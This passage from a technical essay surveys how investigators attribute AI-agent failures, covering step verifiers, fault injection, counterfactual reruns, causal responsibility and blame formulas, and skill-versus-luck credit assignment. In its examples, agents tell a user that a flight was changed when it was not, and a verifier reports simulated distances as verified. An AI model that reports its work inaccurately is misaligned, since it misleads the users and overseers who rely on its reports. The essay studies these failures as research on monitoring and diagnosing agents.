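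Judging only whether a run contained an error was easier, but the models were biased in opposite directions. On software engineering, GPT-5.5 caught 82.0% of the failed runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 31.7% of the failed runs.

Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a verifier with four billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled runs. Most steps in a run are correct, so a model can score well on simple measures by approving everything. To prevent this, they based the reward for a failed run on a product:

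reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps approved × share of wrong steps caught) + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict on the whole run is right, otherwise 0)

A model that approves every step catches no wrong steps, so the product is zero. Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models on held-out runs, and also in bioinformatics, a field it had not trained on.

Scout also improved agents' results without retraining them. When an agent attempted each task several times and Scout chose which attempt to keep, the success rate on Terminal-Bench rose by 8.4 percentage points, to 90.2%. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench (2.4 points, to 78.0%) and BixBench (3.1 points, to 53.2%). Scout chose by estimating the probability that a whole run was correct, so the gains are better evidence that it recognises bad runs than that it finds the step where they went wrong.

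### Breaking the environment on purpose

Fault injection lets researchers study the effects of a known cause. They keep the model and task fixed, introduce one outside fault, and compare the result with a clean run. *When Agentic Executions Fail* applies this design to five applications, including one that writes books and one that screens job applicants. Small programs between the agents and everything they call can delay or corrupt replies, or send requests to the wrong place. All the agents run on the same local model, with its randomness turned off.

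The researchers ran five inputs through each application, once without a fault and once with each of ten faults, for a total of 275 runs. They compared each faulty run with its matching clean run to confirm that the fault had left a signal, then removed every marker showing that a fault had been injected. Five language models then read the telemetry, the automatic record of each call's timing, status and content, and ranked the possible faults. DeepSeek-v4-pro performed best.

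| Class | Injected fault | Runs, out of 25, where DeepSeek-v4-pro had the fault in its top three |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | A tool returns an error | 24 |
| Availability | A request to another agent times out | 23 |
| Performance | A tool replies 15 seconds late | 11 |
| Performance | Another agent replies 15 seconds late | 7 |
| Control and routing | The same call repeats in a loop | 2 |
| Control and routing | A call goes to the wrong tool | 3 |
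| Control and routing | A task goes to the wrong agent | 10 |
| Data and policy | An oversized reply fills the model's context | 0 |
| Data and policy | A tool's output is altered | 4 |
| Data and policy | A safety check approves a request it should block | 1 |

DeepSeek's first guess was right in 24.8% of the faulty runs, against about 9% for random choice. It named the right component in 31% of the runs where there was one to name, and got both fault and component right in 22%. It recognised 22 of the 25 clean runs, but this caution also leads to missed faults. The models usually classified a bypassed safety check as no fault, and an investigator who trusted that classification would then look for the agent's mistake.

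Agents have the same difficulty as the detectors. *AgentCheck* (2026) is a workbench that injects twelve kinds of tool fault. In its tests, five agent configurations averaged 8.6 to 10 passes out of ten when a tool visibly malfunctioned, but 4.2 to 5.2 when a tool returned bad data.

Comparing a run with a clean run of the same input helps if the fault changes something measurable. When Qwen3-14B could compare the two records, it included oversized replies among its top three guesses 55 percentage points more often, and slow tools 35 points more often. The comparison didn't help with the safety check, because the check had also approved the request in the clean run. Recognizing that error requires knowing that the policy required a refusal. The comparison is also imperfect for timing. When the researchers delayed another agent's reply by 15 seconds, the measured time ranged from 3 seconds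 shorter to 26 seconds longer than in the clean run, because the other agent's own working time varied.

Experimenters can inject an agent's mistakes in the same way. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When built by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping the 12,326 that then failed. The decisive error in each run is the inserted one, so no expert has to guess at it.

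Clean runs are also a check on the judge. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, scripted a customer-support agent that always acts correctly, then introduced faults through single edits, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility. A judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply could not detect four kinds of fault, because they left the reply unchanged. It flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs. A smaller model caught 99% of all faults but also flagged every clean run. Detection rates published without a clean-run control are therefore suspect.

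Still, none of these experiments quite tests the choice an investigator has to make. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, a detector chooses among ten outside faults and no fault, and in Who&When, a detector chooses among agents and their steps. An investigator doesn't know in advance whether the cause was an outside fault or an agent's mistake. An injected loop shows why this is hard to tell, because its record contains the same call at least three times, much as it would if the agent had got stuck by itself.

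### Where the faults entered in 95 failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does allow a failure to be attributed to either the agent or its environment. The study traced 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and seven from a second collection, back to the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. A separate instance of Anthropic's Claude read each run, following a written protocol, and no human has yet checked a sample of the records.

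In 71 runs, the fault first corrupted what the agents knew or planned. It began in the coordination between agents in 11 runs, at the interface to tools in ten, in the external environment in two, and in the model or its computing in one. The most common kinds of fault were wrong decisions made with adequate information (40 runs) and fabrications (25).

The figure of two in 95 depends on how the protocol counts faults. An agent usually makes a plan before anything outside it can go wrong, so if the plan contains an error that contributes to the failure, a later outage can't be the earliest fault. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, causally independent fault in 34 of the runs, so mixed failures may be much more common than the 0.8% that Li and colleagues found after splitting their GitHub reports into single faults. The figure also depends on how the categories are divided. The interface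 category includes API clients and browser processes, and some faults there may have been as far outside the agent's control as an outage.

The figure is more informative about benchmarks. If almost every failure in a collection starts with an agent, a method that always attributes failure to an agent rather than the environment will be right on that point nearly every time. High accuracy on Who&When is therefore no evidence that a method would recognise an outside event.

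Even this collection includes runs disrupted by an outside event that its labels don't record. Wang and colleagues searched all the raw logs and found that 26 of the 58 long runs (45%) had crashed when a model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs.

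These labels may be right. An agent may have ruined the run well before the crash, and only one of the 95 faults that Wang and colleagues traced began at the end of a run. But an error is decisive only if correcting it would have made the run succeed, and correcting a web search probably wouldn't have done that if the filter was going to stop the run anyway. The filter is also hard to classify, because its rejection may have depended on what the agents had written, in which case it wasn't exogenous. Printing an answer that nobody produced, however, is a deployment fault.

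The study offers little guidance on how often the environment causes deployed agents to fail. In most of its runs, agents answered questions in a sandbox, and in 92 runs no action touched a shared or third-party system. No price changes, revoked permissions or strikes occurred while the agents worked. The GitHub reports that Li and colleagues collected, in which failed tools were the most common problem, are closer to ordinary use but don't give a rate either.

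Another finding may generalize better. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure became visible. In 41 of these, the contradiction was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Such failures look much more like misjudgments than shocks, whatever started them.

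### Whether the agent should have been ready

An injected fault establishes that an outside event happened, but not whether a careful agent would have been prepared. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much two runs with the same fault and the same result can differ. A user asks an agent to change a flight, and the experimenters block the change but let the tool report success. In one run, the agent tells the user that the flight has been changed and only afterwards reads the reservation, which hasn't changed. In the other, the agent reads the unchanged reservation first and then makes the same false claim.

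He and colleagues check whether valid evidence against the false information enters the agent's context before the agent first uses that information, after it, or never. Their 1,191 faulted runs, across five agent configurations, included 44 in which an agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. The evidence came before the first use in 17 of those runs and after it in 27.

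The 17 are fairly clear misjudgments because the agent had the evidence, though Dekker's caution still applies, since information in a long context can be available without being easy to notice. For the other 27, the verdict depends on whether the agent should have looked sooner. He et al. included only faults that an agent could have exposed through ordinary actions before relying on them, so in every case the agent could have known, but it doesn't follow that it should have. Reading a reservation back after changing a flight takes little effort and seems reasonable. But an agent that repeated every lookup because some tool might be wrong would be slow and expensive, and nobody would call an agent careless for not doing that.

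Foreseeability depends most on how often a fault occurs, and fault injection also removes that information. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, the researchers put a fault in ten of every eleven runs. An agent in ordinary use might meet the same fault once a day or once in ten years, and the record of the faulty run would look the same.

Experimenters could get closer to an answer by varying the warning as well as the fault. For the shop, they would stop the delivery in every run but publish a strike notice in only half. If the agent ordered from one supplier equally often in both halves, it was ignoring the notice. The experiment would measure how the agent responds to a warning, but somebody would still have to decide how hard the agent should search for warnings.

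### What the log has to contain

Investigators can apply these tests only if the log contains the necessary entries. To separate the agent's part in a failure from the environment's, a log would need to record more than the conversation. Tools such as Langfuse already store model calls, tool calls and delays in a structured form, and Huo and colleagues report that OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, now has conventions for agents.

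| What the investigator needs to know | What the log must hold |
|---|---|
| What the agent could see when it acted | Everything in the model's context, in order, kept apart from facts that only the investigator knows |
| Whether a component failed | The status, timing, input and output of every tool call, model call, safety check and message between agents |
| Whether a normal-looking reply was wrong | The intended recipient, the policy in force, an independent reading of the affected data and, where possible, a clean run |
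| Who produced the final answer | Errors from the model provider, and every action by the software around the model |
| Whether anyone can repeat the run | The model version, its settings and the state of the tools |
| What the agent could have found out | Copies of relevant sources as they stood at the time, including those it never opened |

A clean run is easier to compare with a faulted run if their logs line up. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) keeps a faulted call in its position from the baseline record and marks it as faulted, so an investigator can compare the calls one by one.

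A more detailed record can make attribution more accurate, but it doesn't always. Zheng and colleagues cite a benchmark, TraceElephant, in which access to complete traces substantially improved accuracy. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, however, DeepSeek did no better overall with the raw records than with summaries that gave each call one line. The raw records had a median length of about 108,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and the longest ran to about 638,000. Processing them cost $16.45, compared with $1.91 for the summaries. It seems sensible to store everything and begin the analysis with the summaries.

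The item in the last row of the table is the hardest to supply. The shop's log would list every page its agent opened. If the agent never opened the strike notice, the notice would not be in the log, and an investigator a month later would need an archived copy to prove that it was public when the agent placed the order.

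## Would a different action have prevented the failure?

An investigator can find an agent's mistake in a log, but to tell whether it affected the outcome, they have to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The standard tool is the but-for test, which courts also use. Under this test, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, notes that most recent definitions of causation build on this idea, although the simple test sometimes gives the wrong answer.

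The decisive error in Who&When is a but-for cause, meaning the failure would not have happened without it. The benchmark's experts identified it by judgment, without rerunning the agents. Because an agent's run is partly software, an investigator can sometimes go back and change one step, which is impossible with an air crash.

### Rerunning a failure with one change

The procedure has four steps. The investigator

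1. restores the environment to its state just before the suspect step,
2. replaces the agent's action with a corrected one,
3. lets the same agent continue by itself, many times, and
4. compares the success rate with that of reruns in which the agent's original action stays in place.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this with agents that handle refunds, product recalls and damage reports for a simulated online retailer. They run five continuations with the replacement action and five with the original, and their score is the difference between the two success rates. The original action serves as a placebo, because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try without any help. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a random step of 62 failed runs, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, even though they had selected these runs for failing consistently.

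In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the final check found its email to the customer missing or incomplete. Thirteen language models each proposed one repair. Seven rewrote the email at step 43, and all five continuations then succeeded, compared with one in five with the original email. Two others made the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and three of five continuations succeeded, compared with none with the original action. Another changed a refund at step 42, which reduced the number of successes from three to none.

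Two different changes would have helped, so passing the but-for test doesn't identify one step as the mistake. It also doesn't show that there was a mistake, since changing a sensible action can also avoid a failure. Canale and Soulis accept that an effective repair doesn't have to be made at the earliest cause.

The replacement can be either a corrected action or a look-up. Across all 62 failures, repairs that made the agent read something it had skipped raised the success rate by an average of 41.1 points, compared with 46.5 points for repairs that redid the faulty operation. An investigator could test the purchasing agent the same way, by making it open the strike notice before ordering and seeing what it then orders.

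### Why one rerun proves little

Suppose an agent moves a company's customer records to a new database, and the run fails. An investigator suspects step 12, where the agent sent the records in batches so large that the server sometimes rejects them. They restore the state before step 12 and run 40 continuations.

| Action at step 12 | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller batches | 14 | 6 |
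| Original batches | 5 | 15 |

The success rates are 70% and 25%, a difference of 45 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

0.45 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/20 + 0.25 × 0.75/20) = 0.45 ± 0.28,

or 17 to 73 points. The batch size very probably mattered, but the effect could be modest or very large. With 100 continuations of each kind and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to 33 to 57 points.

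Suppose the investigator had tried the smaller batches only once. If the rates above are right, either result would be weak evidence, because the original batches also succeed a quarter of the time and the smaller batches still fail three times in ten. The model samples its words at random and the server accepts or rejects batches at random, so either source of randomness could have changed the result.

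Five continuations on each side, as in Canale and Soulis' experiment, are also too few to judge a single run reliably. Looking up the order at step 34 led to three successes in five continuations, compared with none without the look-up. Even if the look-up made no difference, all three successes would come from the continuations that included it one time in twelve. The average over 62 failures is much more reliable than the result for any one of them.

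### The same strike or a new one

In the database example, each continuation has a new series of rejections. An investigator can instead replay outside events exactly as they happened, but this answers a different question. The difference is clear from the case of the shop that ordered from one supplier and lost 4,900 when a port strike stopped the delivery.

| Chance that the shop is left without stock | One supplier | Two suppliers |
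|---|---|---|
| Same strike replayed | 100% | 10% |
| New events drawn, no strike notice | 5% | 0.5% |
| New events drawn, strike notice public | 40% | 4% |

Replaying the strike tests whether the agent could have avoided this failure, and it probably could have. But the top row is the same whether or not anyone had announced the strike, so we can't use it to tell a misjudgment from a shock.

We can test whether the order was a bad bet by drawing new events and comparing the average costs. Without a notice, ordering from one supplier is a slightly worse bet than ordering from two, since it costs 1,100 on average, including the risk of losing 4,000, compared with 1,020. After a notice, it is a far worse bet, with an average cost of 2,500 compared with 1,160.

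Such a small difference is hard to detect by rerunning. In 20 fresh reruns with one supplier and no notice, there is a 36% chance that no delivery goes missing. The investigator would typically need about 500 reruns of each option to distinguish a difference of 80 from noise.

The 10% in the top row is the second supplier's usual rate of missed deliveries. The investigator has to use that rate because the agent never ordered from the second supplier, and nobody knows whether it would have delivered. If the second supplier had shipped through the same port, the strike would have stopped its delivery too, and the agent's choice would not count as a cause of the failure under the but-for test.

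The new events also have to reflect what someone could have known when the agent acted. Suppose that the night before the agent placed the order, the dockworkers had secretly voted to strike. A simulation that restored the whole world, including the vote, would produce a strike every time and make the order look bound to fail, although nobody outside the union could have foreseen the strike. An experimenter can often set the failure rate for a tool and draw new outcomes, but an investigator has to estimate the odds of a port strike.

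### What has to stay fixed

A fair comparison changes the suspect action and keeps everything before it the same. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) therefore avoids rerunning the full task, since a fresh run can diverge for reasons unrelated to that change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, list three things to control: the state of the environment, the state of the running process, and the history that the agent sees. They also show how easily a restoration can miss something. Using a benchmark whose tools fail at random, they saved 24 states, restored each five times, and continued with a fixed script in place of a model. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

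The saved states had left out the position in the random number stream that determined which tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position, all the copies matched the original. An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have missed the problem. But the final grade did not change in any of these runs, and nobody has measured how much such mismatches affect an agent driven by a model.

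Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, without changing any of the agents' code. By their strictest check, 42 replays matched the original runs. When they reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 did. Most of the extra mismatches without the reset were harmless differences in the text about when a login expired. When they compared only the databases and test results, 66 replays matched without the reset and 70 matched with it.

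Even a matching database may not be enough. In one run, both replay methods passed every check, but the same follow-up program then added a row to the playlist data in one replay and none in the other. The two methods had handled login credentials differently, and the databases did not record that difference.

Another obstacle is that models hosted by companies on shared servers can give different answers to the same input even with their randomness turned off, as Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay*. An investigator who cannot reproduce an exact run can still compare success rates over many runs. That comparison is enough to judge whether an action was a good bet, but without an exact replay it is harder to say what would have happened on this occasion.

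Editing the agent's history without restoring its environment can also put the agent in a situation that no correct run could have produced. For example, if the agent deleted a folder and an investigator removes the deletion only from the log, the folder will still be missing when the agent continues. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend going back to before the event if the aim is to measure its whole effect.

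### Testing an attribution by intervening

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses reruns to check a language model's guess about what went wrong. It divides a log into trials, each beginning where the agents made a new plan. For each trial, the model identifies a suspect step and writes a correction to the plan or to an instruction. DoVer then restores a checkpoint, applies the correction and runs the trial three times. If at least two runs succeed, DoVer classifies the guess as validated. If the agents carry out the correction in at least two runs but make little or no further progress, the guess is refuted. If they make more progress but still fail, it is partially validated. All other results are inconclusive.

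DoVer ran 234 trials on three sets of question-answering tasks. It validated the guess in 49, partially validated it in 16 and refuted it in 46. The other 123, just over half, were inconclusive. After a correction, the success rate was 17.6% on the two harder sets, 27.5% on the easiest one and 49.0% on a fourth set of school mathematics problems.

These figures are hard to interpret because DoVer's rule does not subtract the success rate of a placebo. Suppose every trial had a 27.7% chance of succeeding with no correction, as in Canale and Soulis' random-step control. At least two of three runs would then succeed 19% of the time even with a useless correction, which is close to DoVer's validation rate of 21%. But Canale and Soulis also cite a dataset on which unguided reruns repaired only 6.9% of failures. At that rate, DoVer would wrongly validate just over 1% of useless corrections. The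 rate for DoVer's own tasks could be closer to either 27.7% or 6.9%.

A refutation is informative when the agents carry out the correction. In one trial, the model attributed the failure to a web-browsing agent not finding a file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, which it had already opened, and the trial failed again, so the diagnosis was wrong. In another trial, DoVer told the agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen. Ma and colleagues added the missing tool and improved the handling of PDF files, after which DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive. If an agent's tools don't allow an action, not taking it doesn't show that the agent chose badly. If the missing tool caused the failure, the failure points to a deployment fault.

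Ma and colleagues also question whether a failure has one decisive step. They reviewed 29 Who&When runs and found the labels uncertain in 14, often because the agents had tried several strategies and gone wrong in each. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) addresses the counterfactual question without rerunning the agents. The system first maps which steps used information from which others and traces how possible errors spread. For each plausible cause, a language model then assesses whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point and whether the run would have succeeded if the agent had taken it. In one Who&When run, one agent retrieved a table of films and a second overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it, so the final count was five instead of six. DeFA correctly attributed the failure to the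 second agent.

DeFA identified the exact step in 48.9% to 52.7% of Who&When runs, depending on the underlying model. In the longest runs, of 33 to 130 steps, its best-performing model did so in only 17.2%. On text runs from Who&When Pro, where experimenters had inserted the errors, DeFA reached 76.3% to 80.3%. Tracing how errors spread helped, since accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2% without it. Deng and colleagues did not test the system without its counterfactual question, so the question's contribution to the scores is unknown.

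An imagined rerun uses fewer resources than a real one and can't damage anything, but it may be wrong about what the agent would have done next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a judge who only reads a transcript cannot tell a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. Canale and Soulis's results partly support both approaches. Repairs at the step that most other models had chosen raised success by 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 points for repairs elsewhere. But the models that agreed most often with the others about the step were not reliably the best at repairing the run.

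Shah tests each step by letting the agent decide again, without supplying a correction. Every later step then varies at random too, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter because the agent may happen to avoid the real mistake later. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome, whereas Who&When picks the earliest step whose correction would change it. Resampling can also miss a consistent misjudgment, because if an agent makes the same bad choice every time, letting it choose again changes nothing.

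### Failures with more than one cause

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when something else would have produced the same result. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, so by the test, her throw was not a cause.

Agents can be in Suzy's position. Suppose an agent deletes a folder one second before a scheduled clean-up job would have deleted it. The folder would have been lost anyway, but the agent still deleted it.

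Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's repair is to apply the but-for test while holding some of the other facts fixed. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, those facts must keep the values they actually had. An action is a cause if three conditions hold:

- the action and the outcome both happened,
- there is some set of other facts such that, with those facts frozen as they were, a different action would have prevented the outcome, and
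- the cause contains nothing superfluous.

Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause. Similarly, the clean-up job did not delete the folder. If we hold that fact fixed, the folder survives when the agent doesn't run its command, so the command destroyed it.

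Two causes may also act together. If lightning and a dropped match both start a forest fire and either would have been enough, the 2015 definition treats them as parts of a single joint cause. If the fire needed both, each is a cause by itself. The content filter cut off 26 long Who&When runs, and an agent may have already ruined some of them. In those runs, either the filter or the agent's mistake would have been enough to cause the failure.

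The result of applying the definition depends on a model of which things could vary and how they depend on one another. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any one definition is right, and aims to show that his is useful. Investigators who accept his definition can still disagree about the model, much as accident investigators disagree about where to stop tracing causes.

### Degrees of responsibility

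Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn causation into a matter of degree. Let k be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action alone. The action's degree of responsibility is then

1/(k + 1),

and it is zero if the action was not a cause. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became critical, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is already critical, k is zero, and each has responsibility 1.

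This is useful for failures that build up from small errors. Suppose an agent's report contains five errors, and a checker rejects reports with three or more. Correcting any one error leaves four, which is still too many, so no single error counts as a cause under the but-for test. But if two other errors were already corrected, correcting one more would let the report pass, so each error has responsibility 1/3.

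Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. In the shop's case, if the second supplier would have delivered, the shop runs out of stock only because the agent ordered from one supplier and the strike happened. Changing either one would have prevented the failure, so the order and the strike each have responsibility 1, whether or not there was a strike notice.

Shah uses Shapley values to divide the credit when two of an agent's steps cause a failure only in combination, a case that raises the same double counting. A Shapley value averages how much a step adds to the failure over every possible combination of the other steps. In an artificial example with a known answer, two equally necessary errors received 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step received about zero. The same calculation would give the order and the strike half each, again with or without a notice.

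Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition". It counts changes regardless of their size, so a trivial slip and a disastrous decision count equally if the outcome depends on both. He suggests that responsibility could fall faster, as 1/2^k, or that some changes could carry more weight, but neither alternative would account for what the agent knew.

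### Blame depends on beliefs

Chockler and Halpern reserve the word blame for a measure that does. An agent's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations it considered possible before it acted:

blame = sum over situations of (probability of the situation × responsibility in that situation).

In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But if each thinks he is as likely as anyone else to have the live bullet, each has blame 1/10.

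For the shop, the calculation concerns the order from one supplier and the risk of running out of stock.

| Situation | Responsibility of the order | Probability without a notice | Probability after a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first supplier delivers | 0 | 95% | 60% |
| The first misses, and the second would have delivered | 1 | 4.5% | 36% |
| The first misses, and the second would have missed too | 1/2 | 0.5% | 4% |

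In the last situation, one other thing would have to change before the order became critical, so k is 1. The blame is 0.045 × 1 + 0.005 × 1/2 = 0.0475 without a notice, and 0.36 × 1 + 0.04 × 1/2 = 0.38 after a notice.

The blame calculation accounts for foreseeability because it uses probabilities from before the action. A strike adds a great deal to the sum if the agent thought it likely, and nothing if the agent could not have imagined it, however much damage it did. The actual outcome does not enter the sum. If an investigator used probabilities from after the missed delivery, the first row would disappear and the blame would rise to 0.95.

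The figure of 0.38 still does not show whether the decision was wrong, nor does it mean that the agent deserves 38% of the loss. It leaves out the 4,000 at stake and the 100 that the agent saved. Chockler and Halpern deliberately exclude intentions and alternative actions, which they consider necessary for a moral judgment.

The serious objection is that careless beliefs reduce blame. If the notice was public but the agent never opened it, the agent may still have put the risk at 5%, in which case its blame stays at 0.0475. An agent that had never considered that deliveries can fail would have no blame. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) has a similar problem. It counts an agent as blameworthy only if the agent knew how to prevent the outcome, so an agent could escape blame by never finding out.

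Chockler and Halpern recognise the problem. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor didn't know about the danger, so his blame is zero given his actual beliefs. But the danger was well documented, and a lawyer might argue that he should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. His blame is high if it is calculated from the beliefs he would have had after doing so. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) similarly allows an agent's actual beliefs to be replaced with those that society thinks a reasonable agent would have.

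*Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025) considers a father who gives his daughter a chocolate bar without knowing that it might be poisoned. His ignorance fully excuses him. It would no longer fully excuse him if he had been warned, because he would have no reason to disbelieve the warning unless it contradicted something he knew. The unopened strike notice is a harder case because no warning reached the agent.

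An investigator of an AI agent also has to find out what the agent believed, and logs seldom contain a probability. The investigator could restore the state before the order and ask the model how likely a strike was, but the answer might not reflect whatever led it to choose one supplier. What the agent should have believed may be easier to establish, because the investigator can check whether the notice was public and estimate how much effort finding it would have taken. The shop's agent has blame 0.38 if a careful agent would have looked for the notice and 0.0475 if not, but the formula cannot determine how careful the agent had to be.

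## How much of a bad result was luck?

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, have a way to divide up the 4,900 that the shop lost, which the blame formula doesn't do. They work out how much the shop should have expected to pay, how much the agent's choice added, and how much chance added.

### Value, advantage and nature's moves

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with penalties counted as negative rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return from that state onwards if the agent follows the policy. If the agent first takes some action a and then follows the policy, the average return may be higher or lower than V(s). The action's advantage, A(s, a), is this average return minus V(s).

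*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) begins with two people who each buy a lottery ticket, one of whom wins a million. Both had the same expected winnings whatever numbers they picked, so the winner's choice had no advantage over the loser's, and the million was luck.

To extend this to runs with many steps, Pan and Schölkopf divide each step in two. The agent chooses an action, and then an imaginary second player, called nature, chooses the next state according to the environment's probabilities. Nature's moves have an advantage too:

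B = V(s′) − E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the state that actually followed, and E[V(s′)] is the average value of all the states that could have followed the same action, weighted by their probabilities.

The rest is bookkeeping. If r is the reward for the step, and later rewards count as much as early ones, the agent's advantage is

A = r + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

and adding nature's advantage removes the expectation:

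A + B = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Now add up all the steps. Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The value at the end of the run is zero, because no rewards remain. That leaves

return = V(s₀) + sum of the A terms (skill) + sum of the B terms (luck)

where s₀ is the starting state. Pan and Schölkopf also discount later rewards, which adds a factor to each term but doesn't change the argument.

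Each luck term averages zero because it is the difference between a result and the average of the possible results. If an agent takes a bad gamble, the poor odds lower its advantage before the outcome is decided, so the luck term covers only how the gamble turned out. If the probabilities are right, luck can't explain why an agent keeps losing over thousands of runs.

### Dividing the 4,900

The calculation should compare the agent with the best available policy. No action can beat that policy on average, so every advantage is zero or negative, and the negative ones add up to the loss due to misjudgment. Comparing the agent with its own policy would hide consistent mistakes. If the agent always orders from one supplier, that order is exactly average for its policy and has an advantage of zero, even if another supplier would have been better.

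The shop's best choice is to order from two suppliers, whether or not there is a notice. The table gives costs, so the signs are reversed.

| | No strike notice | Strike notice public |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of the best choice | 1,020 | 1,160 |
| Added by ordering from one supplier (misjudgment) | 80 | 1,340 |
| Added by the missed delivery (luck) | 3,800 | 2,400 |
| Total | 4,900 | 4,900 |

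Ordering from one supplier costs the shop an average of 1,100 without a notice and 2,500 with a notice. If that average is higher than the cost of the best choice, the difference is misjudgment, and anything the shop paid above the average is luck.

The luck averages zero. Without a notice, the delivery arrives 95% of the time and the shop pays 900, which is 200 less than expected. The other 5% of the time, it pays 3,800 more than expected. Since 0.95 × 200 and 0.05 × 3,800 are both 190, the good and bad luck cancel.

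For the same action and the same loss, the notice moves 1,260 from luck to misjudgment and another 140 from luck to expected cost. The strike threat adds that 140 to the expected cost of even a perfect buyer. If the accounting started a week earlier, before anyone knew whether there would be a notice, the notice itself would count as roughly 140 of bad luck.

Luck in this sense includes more than shocks. The strike was foreseeable after the notice, but almost half of the loss still counts as luck because the delivery was more likely to arrive than not. The event also doesn't have to be exogenous, since the odds of nature's moves can depend on what the agent did. Foreseeability affects the measure of luck only through the probabilities, so, as with the blame formula, someone still has to decide which column applies when the agent hasn't opened the notice.

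### Credit that uses later events

An investigator usually knows more than the agent did and can use some of that knowledge to identify luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2021) gives the example of Alice, who joins a soccer game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan, who is very good, scores the winning goal. A simple learning rule would reinforce everything Alice did. But Alice neither knew about Megan's skill nor caused it, so it is fair to include that skill when estimating afterwards what result to expect. A team with Megan would probably have won anyway, so Alice's play gets almost no credit.

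Mesnard and colleagues replace the value V(s) with V(s, Φ), where Φ summarizes what happened later. Given the state, Φ must carry no information about the action. They prove that the resulting credit moves learning in the right direction on average and is no noisier than credit based on V(s) alone.

For the shop, "the first supplier missed its delivery" meets the condition, because the agent's order doesn't affect whether that supplier delivers. "The shop ran out of stock" doesn't meet it, because ordering from only one supplier makes running out more likely. Suppose the agent orders from one supplier half the time and from two the other half. When the first supplier misses, ordering from one costs 4,900 and ordering from two costs 1,400 on average. The expected cost is therefore 3,150, and the order from one supplier gets a credit of −1,750. When the first supplier delivers, the same order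 gets +50. Over many such orders without a notice, the credit averages 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 1,750 = −40. With a notice, it averages −670. Both averages equal the order's ordinary advantage under this policy.

So the method is sound for training, where the averages matter. But in the one run that failed, the order gets −1,750 with or without a notice. An investigator can't use that number, or a replay of the same strike, to judge whether the order was a bad bet.

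Breaking the independence condition has the opposite effect. If Φ reveals the action, the estimate can account for the whole outcome, so every action gets zero credit and the agent learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness. To prevent it, they train a second network to predict the action from Φ, and penalise Φ for any information that improves the prediction. This protection is imperfect: in a simple test, their agent did worse with very little outside noise than at higher noise levels, because it attributed rewards from its own actions to chance.

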